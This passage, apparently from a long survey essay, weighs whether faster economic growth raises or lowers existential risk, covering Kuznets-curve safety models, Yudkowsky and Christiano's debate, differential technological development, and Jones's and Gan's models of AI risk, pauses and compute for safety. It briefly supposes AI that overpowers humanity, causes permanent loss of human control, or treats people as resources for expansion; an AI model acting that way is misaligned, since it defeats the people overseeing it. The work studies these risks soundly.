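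The model requires safety efforts to grow with wealth, not to be adequate already, so low spending today doesn't refute it. If x stayed fixed, the hazard rate would keep rising with technology and catastrophe would be certain at any rate of growth. Safety efforts have increased historically, but the trend is hard to interpret. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly 0.0001% of its output, and regulation adds an unknown amount. People spent nothing three centuries ago, when they had no way of destroying themselves.

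The formula for the hazard rate is equally uncertain. α and β could change as people invent better safety measures or replace dangerous products with safer ones. Actual risk may depend more on which technologies arrive first and how stable governments are. Aschenbrenner warned in 2019 that his curve is hard to test because it spans many centuries. The assumption that people value safety more as they get richer is much more secure than any particular formula, but it isn't enough to show that faster growth makes humanity safer.

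### Does the danger ever end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a temporary time of perils at all. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks how valuable it would be to reduce this century's risk. Suppose the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and much lower afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth approximately

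f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V

where V is the value of the safe future. If r is 20% and the later risk is 0.01% a century, V is worth about 10,000 centuries like the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 82 centuries if the perilous period lasts 5 centuries, but only 3 if it lasts 20. At 50 centuries, it is worth about a tenth of one century, nearly all of it from the perilous period itself. The case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority therefore needs the danger to end soon and to fall very low.

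The Kuznets curve in the 2024 simulation doesn't meet this standard. Risk peaks at about 16% a century and takes nearly six more centuries to fall to a tenth of that. A 65% chance of surviving is compatible with a dangerous period much longer than the one Thorstad thinks the argument requires.

According to a forum *Summary* of one of his papers, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, but raises three objections: the most worrying risks come from technology, not consumption; more work on safety may not be enough to contain them; and real governments may not behave optimally.

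Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond that he was criticising an earlier draft. Their 2024 formula makes risk depend directly on technology, which answers the objection about consumption. But safety efforts can now be relied on to contain the risk only if β is larger than α, an assumption for which they have little direct evidence. The model also still needs policy to be at least roughly optimal in the long run.

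### How well the model fits AI

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* uses the model to present faster AI development as the solution to AI risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't go that far. They write that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that the model doesn't support the view that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, a view they suggest one might read into Andreessen's manifesto.

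Their slides also list building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If the main danger lies in switching on the first AI that can overpower humanity, building it sooner doesn't shorten the exposure the way escaping a nuclear standoff sooner does. AI may create state risk too, for instance if criminals can use widely available models to design weapons year after year. Developing defences faster would help with that, but developing the models faster might not.

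Commenters on the 2019 draft noted a problem with timing, which is that risk in the model takes centuries to start falling, while many people expect advanced AI within decades. If growth raises risk for the next hundred years and a decisive AI arrives in fifty, the safety that greater wealth would later pay for comes too late. One reply suggested that faster growth could compress the whole rise and fall in risk into a few decades, but people would then also have to adopt much stricter safety policies in that time.

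Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if AI runs the economy in place of the human planner, who grows more cautious with wealth. The AI might take account of the risk of human extinction when it decides how much to produce. But if its values became fixed before anyone discovered that growing consumption was dangerous, it might underestimate the risk and do too little about it.

The effect of temporarily delaying advanced AI depends largely on whether AI would end the other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year, and that AI brings a one-off risk but removes all the others if it goes well. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk from the other dangers, so it would improve humanity's chances only if people used the time to reduce the risk from AI by more than that. If the other dangers would continue at the same rate with or without AI, the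 delay would not add to them, and any reduction in the risk from AI would improve humanity's chances.

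## The case that slower growth would be safer

In the Aschenbrenner-Trammell model, safety can catch up with technology because people spend more on safety as they get richer. But money may not speed up every kind of research equally. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for over a decade, asked whether growth was still good for humanity in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). FAI, or "friendly AI", is his term for an AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. He thought growth would still be good if the future resembled the past, but he expected a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

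### Research that more people cannot speed up

Some work goes faster when more people share it, as when a hundred engineers test a hundred designs at once, but other work has to happen in order because each idea builds on the one before. Yudkowsky expected friendly AI to need more of this serial work, including a mathematical theory of how an AI could keep improving itself and remain stable. He thought builders of an unfriendly AI could assemble it from many pieces and would gain more from raw computing power.

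A project takes s + w/n years if it needs s years of serial work and w researcher-years of work that n people can share. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 5 years of serial work and 3,000 researcher-years of shared work from a staff of 100, while making AI safe needs 20 years of serial work and 200 researcher-years of shared work from a staff of 20.

| | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety research finishes after |
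|---|---|---|
| Slow economy | 35 years | 30 years |
| Twice as many researchers in both fields | 20 years | 25 years |
| Same researchers, all working twice as fast | 17.5 years | 15 years |

Doubling the staff puts safety five years behind instead of five years ahead. Yudkowsky said he would rather have until 2055 than until 2035. He added that deliberately slowing the world economy would be a poor use of effort, because one group could barely affect it and many of the methods would be risky. He asked instead whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to promote growth. He was reluctant to publish even his own ideas for raising it, such as a national network of robotic electric cars.

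But growth in output per person doesn't necessarily add researchers. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that such growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have split. The last row of the table shows this case, and safety still finishes first, although its lead shrinks to two and a half years. The reply assumes that growth speeds up thinking as well as chores, but a self-driving car may give a mathematician an extra hour a day without making a hard proof any easier.

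The computer engineer Wei Dai offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. With no growth, people have 100 years to change that ratio. If both efforts grow by 5% a year along with the economy, they have about 36 years.

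In both cases the world has done only 100 units of safety work by the deadline, so growth does harm only if something helpful depends on how many years pass. Yudkowsky suggested that the movement of people worried about AI was growing faster than the economy. If that added 10 percentage points to the yearly growth of safety work, a stagnant world would finish the work after 53 years, well before its deadline, while a growing world would have done only about 1,430 of the 2,000 units by its deadline. But if a stronger economy also helped the movement, raising the 10 points to 12, the growing world would finish in time too. Whether growth helps or harms therefore depends on how strongly the movement responds to it, and nobody in the discussion knew how to measure that.

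### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who later led safety research on language models at OpenAI, thought the argument relied on too many assumptions. In the comments below Yudkowsky's post, he gave each assumption at most an even chance of being true, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that breaking any prediction into enough steps makes it look unlikely, including predictions that came true. He put the odds at no less than 5 to 1 that humanity's future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety research is harder to divide up, and at least 10 to 1 that growth today matters in the long run mainly through its effect on AI. Converting those odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives roughly a half to two-thirds.

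Christiano also argued that growth helps because it speeds up what people are trying to do, such as improving education, science and government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and he expected it to speed up wars and accidents less than those efforts. A faster-growing world would then have fewer wars before reaching any given technology. Yudkowsky asked for a specific story in which this helped with AI. Christiano offered a few, such as developers correctly deciding to delay a risky system because people had become better at judging arguments, but he thought it a mistake to demand a detailed story for such a general benefit. By the end, Yudkowsky accepted that the many good effects of growth might outweigh the lost time, and he and Wei Dai were less sure than when they started.

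The contrast between the two kinds of research has weakened since 2013. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on large models. These experiments need a lot of computing power, and many people can run them at once. Yudkowsky's first argument is much weaker if safety turns out not to require theory that has to be developed step by step, but if such theory is essential, the experiments could make people wrongly confident about safety.

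The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) weighed faster AI research against other dangers, using a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The result was in tension with the view that faster AI research raises the overall risk of extinction, but different inputs could have reversed it.

### When good policy shortens the time

*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a forum post from about March 2022, applies the same worry to particular policies. Cheaper housing near San Francisco, more visas for skilled workers and abundant clean energy would all raise growth, but they would also bring more AI researchers together and cut the cost of running their experiments. If faster AI progress hurts safety more than these policies help it, people who put AI risk above everything else should stop supporting them. The "valley" is the period when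 a government is wise enough to get growth right but not to handle AI.

The post also lists reasons to doubt this. People worried about AI may have too little influence over housing or visas to matter. Advanced AI may arrive before a new policy has any effect, or so late that decades of stagnation would do more damage. And a government that can fix its housing market might also be better at regulating AI.

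Slower growth in the economy as a whole would probably delay AI only slightly at present. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, calculate that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. Ten years of growth at 3% instead of 2% would make the economy about 10% larger. If developers also had 10% more computing power, they would reach each level of computing power about three weeks earlier. General growth would matter much more once AI could no longer take a rising share of the economy's money and electricity. Even now, visas for AI researchers could change the timing by more than three weeks, because they affect the field directly.

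### Changing the order of inventions

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky, but he didn't conclude that speeding up progress was important. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) accepted that faster progress would greatly benefit people over the next century or so. But he argued that if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner, including the invention of dangerous weapons. He considered the balance between kinds of progress about ten times as important as the overall pace.

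Toby Ord reached a similar position in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he points out that the value of moving all progress forward by a year depends on whether that also brings humanity's end forward. Suppose a year of life today is worth 1 and a year in the distant future is worth 100. If humanity will end on a fixed date, the advance replaces a year worth 1 with an extra year worth about 100. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year worth 1. Since people know so little about which is the case, Ord suggests paying more attention to where progress leads than to how soon it arrives.

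In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that governments could permanently ban anything with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere could be fatal. Governments can still influence which technologies come first. EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he offered the principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

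The advantage is easiest to see with two inventions. Suppose people will be able to engineer a deadly virus in 10 years but won't be able to defend against it for 20, and each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe.

| Change to research | Virus | Defence | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 9.5% |
| All research 25% faster | Year 8 | Year 16 | 8 | 7.7% |
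| All research 20% slower | Year 12.5 | Year 25 | 12.5 | 11.8% |
| Only the defence 25% faster | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Defence 25% faster, virus 20% slower | Year 12.5 | Year 16 | 3.5 | 3.4% |
| Virus 25% faster, defence unchanged | Year 8 | Year 20 | 12 | 11.3% |

Speeding up everything helps here, as *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* argues, because it shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy. But changing the order in which they arrive helps much more. The last row shows the case Yudkowsky fears, in which growth speeds up the danger and the defence can't keep up.

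Slowing one technology is difficult but sometimes possible. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews past attempts and finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. Controls on nuclear materials have had some success, while the American government failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s. Bans also become harder as more groups gain the ability to act alone. If each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. Defensive work benefits from the same effect, since a vaccine project can go ahead if only one of 20 potential funders is willing.

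Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommended faster work on defensive technologies in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. He called this approach "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defensive. Like Bostrom, he wants to influence which technologies come first, but he distrusts any central authority powerful enough to choose for everyone and hopes that strong defences would let people live safely without one. Even so, in 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous.

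Jason Crawford, founder of Roots of Progress, regards safety as part of progress. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, he compares humanity to people on a road trip. Everyone agrees that arriving sooner would be better as long as the car doesn't crash. People who study existential risk think the car is out of control and needs better steering, while advocates of progress worry more that it is slowing down. Crawford isn't convinced that slowing down reduces even very large risks, because more knowledge and better technology may be what reduces them.

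The history of ordinary accidents supports Crawford. Americans are roughly 95% less likely to die per mile of road travel than in the early 1920s, thanks to better cars, roads, laws and medicine. But engineers learned much of this by studying crashes, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. His view therefore applies best to dangers that come with early warnings.

### Telling protection from danger

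All these proposals require someone to know which technologies protect people. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows that this can be hard to judge. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI, but it might also let a government control them. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it to only one side before releasing a virus.

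In his original 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies worth hastening. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it would shorten the vulnerable period between dangerous nanotechnology and defences against it. Nielsen replies that this depends on whether superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. He suspects few people would now see building it as protective, and suggests that such judgements may reflect whichever danger people worry about at the time.

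Specialists also misjudge individual inventions. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build stealth aircraft. AI safety research has produced similar surprises. As a step towards safer systems, Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

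But the objection is weaker for some technologies than for others. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before anyone had built one. Fire-resistant buildings and encryption that quantum computers can't break are clearly protective. Sandberg finds general-purpose technologies the hardest to judge because they have so many uses and indirect effects. AI is one of them, so the principle is easier to apply to vaccines than to most AI research.

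### The Limits to Growth

In the oldest modern argument of this kind, growth itself leads to disaster, whichever inventions come first. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and three co-authors used a computer model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to simulate population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution up to 2100. Their standard run assumes that people keep behaving as before. Resources become so costly to extract that industry declines in the early twenty-first century, and the population later falls as food and medical care run short. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The simulated world was stable only when they limited both population and industrial capital.

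*The Limits to Growth* (1972) calculated that known reserves of gold would last 9 years and those of oil 20 if consumption kept growing exponentially. Readers who took these figures as forecasts turned out to be wrong. The world now produces nearly twice as much oil as in 1972, because companies found more and learned to extract it from new places. The book allowed for some of this by also calculating that oil would last 50 years if reserves were five times as large. Its projection for carbon dioxide was more accurate, at about 380 parts per million in the atmosphere by 2000, compared with an actual figure of about 370.

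The larger scenarios are harder to judge because they only begin to diverge clearly around now. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared them with recent data and found that two fit most closely: one in which resources are plentiful and pollution causes a collapse, and one in which rapid technological progress prevents a collapse, though growth still ends. Fifty years of agreement with the data is little evidence of which scenario, if any, is right. Even the worst of them involves a steep fall in population, not extinction.

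### AI in an economy built for growth

O'Neill and colleagues apply post-growth economics to AI. AI researchers call the difficulty of making AI systems follow human intentions and values the "alignment problem". O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy has an alignment problem too, and that an AI built inside a badly aligned economy will probably share that economy's faults.

They describe several ways this could happen. Companies racing for profit and market share have reasons to put speed before safety. AI may concentrate wealth and weaken the democratic institutions that should oversee it. Savings in energy or materials may lead to more production, leaving little or no environmental gain. An AI that learned to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

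The last of these arguments is the least convincing, because developers don't train AI to maximise GDP and an AI doesn't automatically adopt the aims of the economy around it. O'Neill and colleagues would rather have AI *satisfice*, meaning it would meet several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to the extreme. That might be safer, but getting an AI to do it reliably is an unsolved technical problem. The argument about competition is stronger, though it concerns profit and rivalry more than growth. Companies in an economy with no growth could compete even harder, since each could gain customers only at the others' expense.

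Their proposals include limits on the energy and computing power that AI uses, taxes on environmental damage, and a guaranteed job for anyone AI replaces. They would turn the leading AI companies into collectively owned non-profits, or move the work to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They also favour AI tools for specific problems over systems that act on their own. OpenAI's history suggests that non-profit status would not be enough. It began as a non-profit in 2015 but within four years had set up a profit-seeking arm to raise money for computing power.

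The plan treats the arms race mainly as a contest between companies, but governments also compete, and they can do so without economic growth. The Soviet Union more than tripled its nuclear stockpile between 1970 and 1986, to about 40,000 warheads, while its economic growth slowed almost to zero. It also ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, after a decade of economic collapse and famine. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth while speeding up research with military uses.

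Ending growth would also not remove today's nuclear weapons or the knowledge of how to make more. Governments could address the rivalry over AI directly by agreeing to an international laboratory and limits on computing power while their economies kept growing.

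## Jones's calculation: how much extinction risk growth is worth

Limits on AI would slow growth as well as reduce danger, so a government considering them needs some idea of how much extinction risk the growth is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an advanced AI that society can run for T years and then switch off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year carries a chance δ that everyone dies. Afterwards, consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

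He also needs a value for being alive. American agencies put the value of a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If death counts as zero, a year at today's American consumption is worth 6, and a year after the AI has run is worth 6 + gT. Society picks T to maximise

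e^(−δT) · (6 + gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is what survival is worth. Running the AI slightly longer raises the second factor at the rate g but risks losing all of it at the rate δ. The two effects balance when δ(6 + gT) = g, so

T = 1/δ − 6/g

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. If δ is 2%, the formula gives a negative number, so society never starts the AI. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

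The table adds two more rates of risk and repeats the calculation for people who gain less from extra wealth. Their *relative risk aversion*, γ, is 2 instead of 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

| Yearly risk | Years run, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years run, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
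| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safer AI can lead society to accept a higher total risk, because people run it for much longer. Accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction is only slightly better than refusing it, raising expected welfare from 6 to 6.7. Stopping the AI after 20 years would bring nearly four-fifths of that gain with a total risk of 18%.

### Why curvature decides

With γ above 1, the value of extra consumption shrinks so quickly that welfare has a ceiling. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth

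u = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The value is 6 today, 6.9 for people ten times as rich, and never more than 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore add 1, while extinction would take away 6. If incomes would otherwise stand still, people should accept a one-off risk p in exchange for unlimited wealth only if 7(1 − p) is at least 6, which means a risk of 14% or less.

In a second model, Jones assumes the economy grows at 2% a year without AI. Building AI carries a one-off risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, brings either 10% annual growth or immediate unlimited consumption. The death rate is 1% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years, though AI may halve that rate. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

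| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones favours values of γ above 1. At 1 or below, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. When γ is 2 or 3 and AI does nothing for health, stopping is better in his model unless the AI is quite safe. A survey he cites in later work asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the existential risk from AI. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and both figures are above the 4.9% limit.

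These limits depend heavily on how fast the economy would grow without AI. If that growth were zero forever, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 for an AI that brings 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 12%. Even an AI that only restored growth from zero to 2% would be worth a risk of nearly 8%. This supports the concern about stagnation, though the Empty Planet slowdown would take generations and so would raise the limit by less. Jones also leaves out other extinction risks in a world without AI, so he doesn't address Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that stopping may be dangerous too.

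Trammell argues that the ceiling on welfare may rise over time, because an unlimited fortune can buy a better life today than it could a thousand years ago, before modern medicines and electronics. If AI invents things that no amount of money can buy now, a fixed ceiling of 7 understates how much it could improve people's lives.

The answer also depends on who decides. At γ = 2, a person with average American consumption would refuse to run an AI with a 2% yearly extinction risk. Someone with the same attitude to risk but half the consumption would run it for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones says poorer countries might therefore tolerate more danger than rich ones. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average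 person. But extinction risk falls on everyone, including people who would have refused it.

Growiec and Prettner set a much stricter limit. In their baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, a planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. The planner would also accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it took at least 196 years to do so. The two answers match because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the future's total weight. With logarithmic utility, the limit on one-off risk rises to 45%.

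Their low limit, and so their case for an almost complete stop, depends on an extremely high value of life as well as on curvature. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. That is roughly what one would get by entering yearly consumption in dollars and setting the threshold at one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times yearly consumption, or about $20 million, whereas Jones uses a multiple of 6. Using Jones's multiple in their baseline would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

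### When AI also saves lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved mortality, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones measures longer lives in the same units as extinction. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Extra years of life also lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

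Most of the increase comes from health. Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year. With a 1% yearly chance of dying, the rest of a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present welfare. With a 0.5% chance, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. Someone offered the longer life with no extra income should accept a risk of up to 25% to get it.

So in this version of the model, building AI is worthwhile even if it is quite dangerous. This result depends most on the assumption that people can't get the same medical progress more safely. Jones assumes that mortality stays at 1% forever without AI, although medicine has improved for well over a century without it. If ordinary research could halve mortality after 50 years, the limit at γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 20%. Specialised AI tools for drug discovery might lower it further, since they could provide some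 of the cures without the danger of a more general system.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones reduces the discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption with γ = 2. Without health benefits, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With health benefits, it rises from 30% to 91%, partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But even if the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount at all, doubling their lifespans is still worth a 50% risk of extinction.

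These results treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The risk to each person is the same, but in the second case humanity survives. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risk. Nick Bostrom has since built his own model based on the lifespans of people now alive.

### Paying for a safer AI

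Even if AI development goes ahead, society can choose how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones concludes that spending 5 to 10% of income a year for a decade or two could be reasonable, even if people care only about those already alive.

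He then builds a model with a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions he recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

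Jones's recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with his value of life. Removing all the avoidable risk, half a percentage point, would be worth $50,000 a person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. The recommended programme would cost about $134,000 a person and remove only a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to use ten-year blocks for income but single years for the value of life. With both in the same units, the baseline would justify no spending, and 15.8% would be about right for an extinction risk of 10%.

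The broader case for more safety spending doesn't depend on such large sums. One per cent of one year's GDP is $850 a person. At $10 million a life, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. Actual spending is far lower. The Indian news site DT Next puts it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. The first precautions may also reduce risk at a much lower cost than his model assumes, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces it.

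Growiec and Prettner's figures are larger still. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption in their scenario grows at 30% a year, living on an eighth of it would set people back only about seven years.

### Waiting for a safer start

Jones compares building AI now with never building it, but notes that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. His second model can also be used to evaluate waiting. With γ = 2, 10% growth from AI, no health benefits and a 4% risk of extinction, building AI now is slightly better than never building it. Waiting ten years is better still if safety research lowers the risk to below 2.9% in that time. With the same assumptions but a 10% risk, never building AI is better than building it now, but waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 3% is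 better than either.

In a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden adds non-AI growth and pauses to Jones's first model. When the economy can grow at 2% without AI, people have less reason to keep a dangerous AI running. With almost logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case. In another case, society never starts it.

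Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the loss from delay outweighs the gain in safety. The pause helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either people discount the future lightly or the risk falls by the larger amount. But the best case raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses are around 0.4%.

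Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the AI's yearly risk keeps falling while people wait. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found pause lengths that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not always the best overall. Such a search can reject a short pause without testing a much longer one that would be better than no pause. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in more cases, so the original table understated the case for waiting. All these results assume that a pause makes AI safer. Houlden points out that this requires investment in safety research, since time alone is unlikely to help.

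Waiting can also be worthwhile because it lets people find out how large the danger is. Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 10 if it is safe and permanent harm worth 100 if it isn't, with a 5% chance that it isn't. Adopting it now is worth 4.5 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefits to 9 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 8.55 on average, because people can then reject it if it is dangerous.

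Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem for an economy with many industries. They conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will adopt it too quickly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

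Their case for delay assumes that people learn about AI's harms as time passes. Gans (2024) instead assumes that people learn mainly by using AI. Waiting then teaches them little, and faster adoption is usually better, especially if they can reverse it. This reasoning may apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because its maker can withdraw it, but it doesn't apply to an AI that might kill everyone.

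### Limits on speed and on risk

A regulator may have to act before it knows which kind of learning matters more. The company developing an AI may also know more about it than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, find that the rule with the best worst-case result in this situation is a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

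The cap works because companies in the model have a reason to take too much risk but no reason to take too little. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows has seen signs of danger or wants to keep the option of stopping, and on average its extra caution does the public no harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case result, the cap is the only one a regulator would always still want to enforce later.

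Their result favours a controlled pace because scaling up is irreversible in the model, but it doesn't establish what pace a regulator should set. The right cap could rule out all progress for years if the early evidence is bad, or be so loose that no company ever reaches it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company and its regulator. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and safety research. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. At full speed, the company goes from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a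 year.

By the end, an AI without any new safety measures would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which at the assumed productivity takes at least 17 months with all the company's computing power. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both promises.

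His main proposal is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Because the company's total computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Even with safety research near the lowest productivity at which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

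In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company doesn't delay development. It moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the original risk is lower. So the first plan involves a delay and the second involves full speed with more safety work, but both depend on safety research being productive enough.

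Jones's limits can help judge the remaining risk if one treats a permanent loss of control as equivalent to extinction. At γ = 2, a remaining risk of 8% is too high for 10% growth alone but acceptable if AI also halves mortality. A risk of 51% is too high in both cases. Halving the risk from a very dangerous technology can be well worth doing, but the remaining risk may still be too high to justify building it.

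Gan represents competition between developers only as a deadline, but he describes two other 2026 papers that model the race itself. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh study pacing in a race with a fixed safety threshold. Competition matters for Jones's calculation because he assumes that a single decision settles the risk for everyone. At γ = 2, one AI with a 4% risk of extinction is barely worth building for the growth it brings. If three rival companies each build one and the risks are independent, the total risk is 11.5%, nearly three times that limit. The second and third AIs may also add little to growth.

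## Bostrom's argument: what delay costs people now alive

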